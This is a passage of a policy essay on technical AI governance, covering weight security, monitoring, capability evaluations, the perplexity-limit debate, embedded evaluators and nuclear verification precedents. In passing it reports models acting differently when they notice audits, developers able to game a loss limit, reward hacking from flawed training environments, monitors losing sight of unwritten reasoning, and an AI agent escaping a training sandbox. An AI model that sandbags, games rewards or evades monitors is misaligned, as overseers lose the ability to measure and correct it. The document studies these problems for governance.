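Strong security can also hide a project from the public and the regulators who should oversee it. The draft standard for level 5 includes intensive monitoring of the most trusted staff and restrictions on them after they leave. These measures would hinder whistleblowers as well as spies. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which would also make it easier to keep secrets from regulators and the public.

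But guarding a model doesn't require hiding the project's purpose, and engineers can design secure systems that allow inspectors in. Under the draft standard, people need the highest clearance only to enter the most secure areas unescorted. An inspector without that clearance could enter with an escort, although the escort would presumably work for the company.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, but so far the company is only checking itself. If an outside body could run the same check, it could confirm that a sealed data centre was using the model that evaluators had tested, without getting a copy of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more speculative option, in which an AI inspector reads the code on site and reports only whether the project complies. Outside evaluators working inside AI developers could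 provide some oversight sooner.

Developers need to plan for inspectors' access as early as they plan for security. Once a developer has built a shielded facility and fixed the design of its network, adding a trusted terminal or a tamper-evident log for outsiders could be slow and expensive. Research on how to provide this access would be useful in all three scenarios, and would give a nervous rival a better source of information than spies.

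The other worry is that very strong security might help a small group use AI to concentrate power. Delaney and colleagues include such concentration among the dangers they consider, although they found better cybersecurity desirable in almost all of their strategic visions. If nobody outside can copy the best model, whoever commands the people inside has an advantage that others may struggle to match. The expense could add to the problem. IFP expects full-scale level 5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, so if a law required them for every advanced model, only governments and the largest companies could afford to develop one. Tying the safeguards to how dangerous each model is, as the American policy proposal does, would spare many smaller developers this expense.

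Weak security is a bad remedy for concentrated power because it makes models available to the most skilled thieves, not to the public. Good security can also restrain insiders. The draft standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, which would make it harder for one employee to alter a model secretly. This requirement does little against a chief executive or president to whom both people answer. Restraining such a leader would require one of the two authorisers to come from outside the organisation. The White House memorandum, by contrast, is intended to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the American military depends. That protects soldiers from a sudden loss of service, but it also removes one possible check on the government.

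### What monitoring offers different users

Monitoring, like weight security, can be useful in every scenario. The table gives examples of what a domestic regulator, a treaty body and a government in a race could each learn from three kinds of monitoring.

| What is monitored | Racing government | Treaty body | Domestic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | How large a model a rival could train | Whether declared chips match the chips a country has | Which companies could exceed a legal threshold |
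| Who leads, and by how much | Whether it can afford to slow down | Whether one side is gaining by cheating | Which companies need the closest supervision |
| Dangerous capabilities | What new weapons a rival might soon have | When an agreed limit should take effect | When a developer must add safeguards |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced chips obtain licences naming each buyer. Officials would then have a list to compare with what inspections, cameras and chip location checks reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues also think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and treat hidden sites as one of the main ways to cheat.

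A count of chips is also some evidence of capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. But that correlation describes models in general, and a company that distils a rival's model or steals its research ideas can do better than its chips would suggest. Compute is therefore a better guide to who could train a very large model than to who leads.

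Outsiders who judge the lead by released models can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's unreleased model shows. Distillation can instead make a company look more capable than it is, because a company that copies another's answers may come close on tests without being able to build the next generation itself. Anthropic warns in a statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. Public test scores would not reveal such a model. The White House memorandum tells intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, so at least the US government already wants estimates of the lead.

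Early detection of dangerous capabilities is the most useful of the three to a regulator, because it could determine when stronger security is required. If that security takes years to build, a warning that comes when the model is finished is too late. The regulator would need a forecast, or at least tests on models still in training.

### Who holds the information

The same dataset can ease a rivalry or intensify it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, but American analysts can only estimate the lead to within nine months either way. China could be three months ahead, so a pause for safety work looks reckless. If better data narrows the error to three months, the analysts know the American lead is at least three months, and their government could use some of that time for safety work.

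Chinese analysts with the same data would learn that their country is at least three months behind. Beijing might then seek an agreement, speed up, or try to steal the leading model. If only Washington has the data, it may slow down without provoking anyone, but it may equally decide to press its advantage, and Beijing would have no way of knowing which.

Shared information is more likely to reassure both sides, at least about what they have promised. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. A joint inventory of AI chips could provide similar reassurance. A national total can support an agreement on compute, but a map of each data centre's power and cooling would also show an attacker what to target. Inspectors may need the map, but they can keep it confidential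 and publish only the total.

A team that wants its work to stay useful can be fairly confident about controls on insiders, the other measures that bring developers up to level 3, and chip inventories. Each has a user in all three scenarios and does some good without keeping a rival government uninformed. Full isolation and precise estimates of the lead could do more good or serious harm, depending on who uses them. A team working on isolation can reduce the risk by designing access for inspectors at the same time. A team estimating the lead should decide who will receive the results before collecting data.

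## Evaluation science beyond domestic regulation

Estimating a country's lead in AI requires measuring what its models can do. A treaty that limits capabilities needs the same measurements, and so does a law that places extra duties on developers of dangerous models. Much of evaluation science is about whether the results are meaningful once somebody has access to a model. People commonly assign the field to domestic regulation because a foreign rival can refuse to be tested, which is a fair point about access but doesn't apply to this part of the research.

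Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected. Many governance plans rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to add a safeguard if a model has a particular dangerous ability. If the evaluation misses that ability, the developer won't know to add the safeguard.

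### What a measurement has to get right

A valid test measures what people take it to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon, which is based on how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 blog post, objects that METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. A short task might be a web search, while a long one might be a machine-learning project that requires specialist knowledge. A model that learned more about machine learning could therefore get a longer time horizon without getting better at long tasks in general.

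A reliable test gives roughly the same result when repeated. Single tests are noisy, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a new version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

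Error ranges matter because people draw conclusions from small gaps. On Anthropic's own version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The three-point gap might be a real difference or noise. The scores also can't be checked against Epoch's public ones, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests and too little data links the two scales, according to the online summary *Epoch AI*.

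The gap also illustrates a third problem, elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so some of the three points may come from the extra effort it put into its own. Outside evaluators are usually at a disadvantage in elicitation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on a model that Anthropic released in 2024, inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access. It warned that such testers could miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually bring out with far more time and later techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

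Even a good test becomes less useful as models improve. The best model scored 43.9% on the question-answering test MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Harder questions postpone this problem, but they don't help when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. When Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four recent models, Fable 5.2 showed the least misbehaviour and also the most awareness that it was being tested, 机器之心 reports. Its low rate of misbehaviour may mean that it is the best behaved of the four, or only that it is the best at noticing audits.

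### One test in three settings

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a way to test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Evaluators ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 35 of another 100 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. Groups of 400 with the same success rates would narrow it to between 9 and 21. (These numbers are invented.)

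A domestic regulator might require extra safeguards if a model raises the rate by 25 points. The small trial can't rule out an increase that large and the large one probably can, so the regulator has to decide whether to require the safeguards when only a small trial is available. Because the company may appeal, another laboratory should also be able to repeat the test from the written instructions.

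In a race, a government could run the trial on its own country's models to decide how closely to guard them. It could also test a rival's models if they are open-weight or available to the public. It doesn't have to persuade anyone else of the result, so it might accept a rough trial and plan for the upper end of the range, 27 points. But it can't test a model the rival keeps secret, which is the best reason for the low score evaluation science got for a race in the earlier example with invented payoffs.

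If two states agreed on a 25-point limit, each would want its own models to score low. Either could lower the score by recruiting unusually clumsy novices or giving them a badly configured model. So the agreement would have to specify how hard the testers must try, and the states would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use.

All three users need to know how large a trial must be, how much effort elicitation takes, and whether success in a simulation predicts success with a real weapon. Answering any of these questions would help all three.

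Other evaluation work is tied to the wording of particular laws. California and New York, for example, use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for legal duties. A tool that counts operations exactly as those laws prescribe would help companies comply, but it could still miss the models that matter most. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Research on how well training compute predicts ability would help both legislators and treaty negotiators choose a better threshold.

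A team can check whether its project depends on a particular law by deleting the law's name from the research question. "How much testing is enough to show that a model lacks an ability?" still makes sense, but "What must a developer put in the report that this law requires?" doesn't. Work on the second kind of question can be very valuable while the law is in force.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

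In November 2026 a measurement problem became politically urgent without any new law or treaty. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

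Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

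Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Developers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

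OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The measure sums up a broad range of ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that no test has yet found.

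But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while the proposed limits concern how AI compares with people. Somebody would have to work out which human abilities a given score corresponds to. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

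The first published figures also raised doubts about reliability. Pachocki released scores for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures may not correct for this change, which matters because a model that treats "governance" as one fragment has to make one hard prediction, while a model that splits the word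 in two makes two easier ones.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' curves can be compared only in shape, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

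The first drawback is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

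Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

The index belongs to a competitor of OpenAI, so independent evidence is useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrects for the different ways they split text. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's public index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the best models' progress, from 27 points over two years to about 14.

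This supports Kaplan's objection, though halving the pace would still be a large effect. The true effect could easily be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov also found little difference between code and ordinary web pages, which eases one worry about OpenAI's figures.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Developers usually want high scores on tests, so evaluators watch for models that have seen the answers. A limit would give developers a reason to score badly. In the example above, if the model had given the third word a probability of one in a million instead of 1/8, its perplexity would have been 200 instead of 4, even though it predicted the other two words just as well. Ivanov's extreme case is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity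 no matter how capable it is.

Real methods of raising pretraining loss would be subtler. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing the learning rate late in pretraining, adding a second training objective, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning could later make up for any harm to the model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it costs a company nothing. A company that wanted a low score on a broad capability index, however, would have to sell a worse product or lie.

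The third objection is that a cap would lead developers to take smaller pretrained models and give them much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to seek the reward by bad means. Flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents.

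Kaplan also cited the alignment audits of four models that went through the same later training. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested in the same audits. Even without that problem, four models from one company would be weak support for a policy.

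OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people have less to read when they check on a model. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too. Nobody can yet say which danger is greater. A direct measure of how much a model can do without its monitors noticing would help settle the question. It would also suit Altman and Brockman, who want to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor models.

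Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure a model's ability after all training is complete, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each added measurement has its own problems of validity and elicitation.

Other researchers would measure the effort companies put into improving AI capabilities instead of the capabilities themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute used for this work. They admit that their basic auditing method is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Companies would have a strong reason to relabel capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that experts would apply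 consistently and that still slows progress when companies try to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave some capabilities research outside the limit.

Perplexity is a reasonable measurement to use alongside others, but a poor choice as the only limit. Its usefulness to a government depends on access. A regulator could have a developer run its pretrained model on a secret text. A government in a race could run a rival's open-weight models on such a text itself, but it couldn't test closed models this way, because a public chat service doesn't reveal the necessary information about the pretrained model. Two states would also have to agree on a text, since a model trained mainly on Chinese might do badly on English without being any weaker.

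Kaplan replied to Pachocki's essay only twelve days later. Ivanov could contribute in that time because Epoch's public index and the open-weight models already existed. Anyone who had started building an index in response to the essay would have had nothing to offer by then.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest recent improvement in access also came without a legal mandate. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

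OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access of this kind matters because companies' best models are often unreleased. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to test these internal models directly. He also supports a waiting period after training, so that somebody has time to test a new model before the company uses it to develop more powerful AI.

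METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of inside access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator without inside access could hardly have established.

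The explanation is open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the public index doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI was then too weak to do much research. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and could be the same change in training methods arriving later. This is a problem of validity, because measuring an acceleration doesn't identify its cause. Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

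Evaluators thus got deeper access than testing usually involves, but the companies gave it voluntarily, chose the evaluators and set the terms. A company under competitive pressure could presumably offer worse terms later. The two arrangements also cover only American developers. For a treaty, a foreign government would need evaluators it trusted, and the Chinese government might give little weight to METR's reputation with the US government.

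### Doubts about whether evaluations help

*Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (Mukobi, 2024) asks whether better tests reduce risk at all. Tests may add little to what people learn from watching AI in use, and companies and governments may fail to act on the results. Tests could also do harm, for example by drawing attention to an ability that somebody then turns into a weapon. The paper predates the events of autumn 2026, but these doubts are still reasonable, and how serious they are depends on the scenario.

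An evaluation result is most likely to lead to action under domestic regulation or a treaty, where a law or agreement can specify the consequence in advance. In a race, a government might learn that its model is dangerous and deploy it anyway. It could still use the result for smaller decisions, such as how closely to guard the model or which military systems to keep it out of.

Voluntary action has a mixed record. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, so it was responding to an incident rather than a test result. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least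 six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment. The timing suggests that the report may have influenced Anthropic, but doesn't prove it.

False reassurance is a danger in every scenario, and it is the one research can do most to reduce. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would find the ability 30% of the time if it were there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 15%. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 80%, the same result would lower the chance to about 5%. Evaluators can estimate their detection rate by training models to hide a known ability and measuring how often their methods recover it.

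Mistakes of this kind would probably do the most harm under a treaty, because a state that trusted a false result might give up its lead to a state that was cheating. A government in a race has reason to distrust any low score from a rival, but it could still misjudge its own models. Under domestic regulation, a company might use a pass on a weak test to argue against further checks.

Evaluations can also help competitors, and this problem is worst in a race. A published score can show a rival how far behind it is, and a good test gives every developer a target to train for. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but published them because shared safety measures seemed more urgent. Anthropic instead redacted METR's report, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers.

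A domestic regulator can avoid most of this by receiving results in confidence, and states with an agreement could exchange them privately. In a race, evaluators could publish their methods for estimating error and detecting hidden abilities while restricting the scores and the test questions. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators, as METR's readers already do.

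## Building tools before anyone asks for them

Many people in technical AI governance want to build tools for rules that no government has yet adopted, so that the tools are ready when somebody asks, as Epoch's index was in the argument over perplexity. Their argument has four premises:

1. A policy window for the tool may open.
2. The window will be shorter than the tool's lead time, so a team that waits for it will finish too late.
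3. If the tool is ready, somebody with the power to adopt it will do so.
4. The cost of building the tool and keeping it ready is bearable, even if no window ever opens.

Barnett and Scher reason this way when they argue that the means to halt AI development should be built before governments want a halt. The argument needs all four premises, and some have much better evidence than others.

### How policy windows open

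The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He found three processes running largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the public mood and the people in office change. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, and a major new policy is most likely if a workable proposal is already available. Officials rarely have time to develop one then, so advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to.

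Kingdon studied domestic policy, and an international agreement might leave more time for technical work. But Baker and colleagues point out that severe threats have sometimes made even rivals cooperate quickly, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UN Security Council ordered all states to act against terrorist financing 17 days after the 2001 attacks. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack, or a near miss, could have a similar effect.

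Interest in verification has already grown faster than most teams can build tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes an appeal for government support that leading figures at AI developers made in July 2026. A team that had started a four-year project at the beginning of 2025 would have been less than halfway through by then.

Talks between governments can also make the lack of a tool matter more. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the US-China discussions on AI safety that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit as vulnerable to worries about intent, access, verification and security. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create some of that time by talking. Less of that time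 would be used up if a working tool already existed.

The premise about short windows still needs to be checked for each tool. Governments could send inspectors to count chips within weeks of agreeing to admit them, so years of preparation would add little. Preparation would be more useful for a tamper-proof enclosure that two hostile states both trust.

### Option value

Being able to act when an opportunity arises has option value, but economists first developed the concept to explain why waiting can be better than acting now. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The development is irreversible, and people may learn later how much the wilderness was worth.

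Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 if left alone. If the government had to decide now, building would be better, because the valley is worth 8 on average. But suppose the government could wait a year and learn what the valley is worth, and the delay would reduce the dam's value to 9. It could then keep the valley if it turned out to be worth 16, and build the dam otherwise. Waiting would be worth 12.5 on average, which is 2.5 more than building now.

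If the government delayed but learned nothing, it would build the dam and get 9. The information is therefore worth 3.5, but the delay itself loses 1. Economists call the 3.5 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), starts from the observation that companies can't recover the money they put into most investments, but can delay making them. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and it should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how this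 approach relates to the older work on wilderness.

Building governance tools early means spending money that can't be recovered, such as four years of a research team's salaries, when waiting would reveal more about the politics. But waiting can also mean missing the window for using the tools, which can be just as irreversible. Finished research gives a government the option of adopting a tool without obliging it to do so.

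The two main uncertainties are whether politicians will want a tool and whether it can work. The first will become clear with time, but the second requires research. This favours a small, early project to test feasibility, even when it is too soon to pay for the full tool.

### An example with and without a rush

The table uses invented numbers. A tool costs 2 to build and is worth 30 if it is ready when a window opens, and the chance of a window is 20%.

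| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.2 × 30 − 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and finish after the window closes | – | 0 |
| Wait, then capture 80% of the value by fast research | 0.2 × (24 − 2) | 4.4 |
| Build now, which raises the chance of a window to 25% | 0.25 × 30 − 2 | 5.5 |

If the lead time is longer than the window, a team that waits should see this in advance and never start, so waiting yields 0. Building now is then worthwhile if the chance of a window is above 2/30, or about 7%, so a team can justify building early even if it thinks a window is unlikely.

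Waiting becomes the better choice if the research can be done quickly. A team that waits saves the cost of 2 in the 80% of cases where no window opens, an average saving of 1.6. It loses 6 in the 20% of cases where one does open, an average loss of 1.2. Waiting therefore comes out ahead by 0.4, and it stays ahead as long as a rushed project would capture more than about 73% of the value.

In the last row, the team's early work makes a window five percentage points more likely, and building now is again the better choice. Any increase above 1.3 points would be enough. Nobody could measure an effect that small on an event that might happen only once, so the choice between building and waiting can depend on a number that can only be guessed.

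The more a tool costs, the more early work has to raise the chance of a window to justify building now. If the tool cost 5 instead of 2, building now would yield 1, while waiting and relying on fast research would yield 3.8. Early work would have to raise the chance of a window by more than 9 percentage points to make up the difference.

A team can also do part of the work in advance. Suppose it spends 0.5 on a design and a prototype, and the remaining 1.5 only if a window opens. If the head start lets it capture 90% of the value, the expected value is 0.2 × (27 − 1.5) − 0.5 = 4.6, which is better than either building everything now or waiting. This assumes that the design and prototype remove much of the delay, which will be true of only some tools.

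### Whether a ready tool makes a window likelier

Critch, a computer scientist, made the best-known argument for building tools early in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020). He thinks the most useful thing technical researchers can do about the gravest risks from AI is to anticipate what society will demand of the technology over the next 10 to 30 years. Laws and professional standards usually have to look achievable before anybody will adopt them. If the necessary techniques are ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim that a demand is impossible to meet, whether or not they believe it. This is harder to claim when somebody has published a solution, and harder still when a competitor is already using it.

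Critch also warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are. If people learn that demands described as feasible often aren't, a demonstration will no longer persuade anyone.

The dispute over tracking exported chips fits this account. The chipmakers' association called the requirements potentially infeasible, an objection that would be hard to defend if a tracker had survived attacks by skilled testers. But publishing a weak prototype could set a rule back, because failing those tests would strengthen the objection.

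Critch illustrates the argument with examples, such as research on fairness and on understanding how models work, but doesn't test it against cases. At least one well-known case points the other way, because the law came first and forced companies to finish the tool. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut their cars' main pollutants by about 90%, although the industry said it didn't have the technology. After some delay to the deadlines, most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year.

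A government can take such a risk with its own companies because it can extend the deadline if they fail. Two rival countries can hardly agree to stop training large models on the assumption that someone will later invent a way to check compliance. Critch's argument is therefore probably stronger for treaties than for domestic law.

A theory of arms control gives another reason to expect this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but inspection can also expose a state's weaknesses to its rival. If the least inspection that would catch cheating is more than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides want one and would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers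 between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

The same problem is severe in AI. An inspector who could see what every chip was running could also learn research secrets, and might steal the model weights. A tool that confirms only that a declared job obeys the rule would reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy, and might make an agreement possible.

But Coe and Vaynman show only that the conflict has blocked agreements. States may have other reasons to refuse even if engineers remove it. Kingdon's account also suggests caution, because windows open when problems or politics change, and a ready proposal mainly improves the chance that something comes of them. This makes little difference to the worked example, which counts a benefit only when a window leads to adoption. It does affect what a funder should expect, because even excellent research would probably go unused until a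 crisis or election created an opening.

### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear arms control provides one case in which early technical work ended in a treaty and another in which it didn't.

Governments were trying to detect underground nuclear tests decades before they agreed to ban them. In 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a network of up to 170 land stations, which they thought could identify explosions down to about five kilotons. New American test data soon suggested that they had been too optimistic. The United States and the Soviet Union then failed to agree on how many inspections they needed to check suspicious tremors. In 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Countries went on to set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions underground.

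The research continued anyway. The American programme Vela Uniform paid for a worldwide network of standardised seismographs, whose records also helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. The group held large trials in 1984 and 1991 and started a third in 1995.

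Negotiations on a complete test ban began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers except China had paused their testing. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. By then the third trial was running, and the treaty's monitoring system grew out of it. Ola Dahlman, the Swedish seismologist who had chaired the group since 1982, went on to chair the treaty organisation's working group on verification.

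The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and several other countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

The Trilateral Initiative began in September 1996, the same month countries signed the test ban. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted a way for the agency's inspectors to verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning how the warheads were made. Their solution was an information barrier. An instrument measures the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer inside the barrier compares the reading with agreed limits. Inspectors see only a light that shows whether the container passes. A pass might confirm, for instance, that the plutonium is weapons-grade and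 that the container holds at least an agreed amount.

The partners demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model legal agreement. They ended the initiative in 2002, and neither country ever put the system into use.

This counts against the premise that somebody will adopt a tool once it is ready. It also counts against the expectation that an agreement will follow once inspectors no longer learn too much, since information barriers were designed to solve that problem. The initiative does support the premise about short windows, because it started when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good and finished six years later under two new presidents with other priorities. If engineers had started in 1986, they might have had something to offer in 1996. But the two governments may have been willing to pay for studies because studies committed them to nothing, in which case an earlier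 start wouldn't have helped.

Governments asked for the work in both cases, so the number of other people who could use the results explains the difference better than early official demand does. Seismographs also record earthquakes, and American intelligence agencies wanted to know about Soviet nuclear tests with or without a treaty. The field therefore had money, students and working equipment through long periods when a test ban was out of reach. By contrast, hardly anyone but a nuclear inspector needs an information barrier. Later disarmament research has built on the idea, so the effort wasn't entirely wasted, but no one was running the system as political conditions changed.

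By this comparison, signed records of what chips ran resemble seismology, and devices that only hostile states would need resemble the information barrier.

Two cases can't show how often early research proves useful, particularly when people remember them because of how they ended. The seismologists also had 38 years between the Geneva meeting and the treaty, and few people expect AI policy to take that long.

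### Waiting for AI to do the research

The most serious argument for waiting is now that researchers could build the tools quickly once someone asks for them. That looked unrealistic a few years ago, but AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that develop them.

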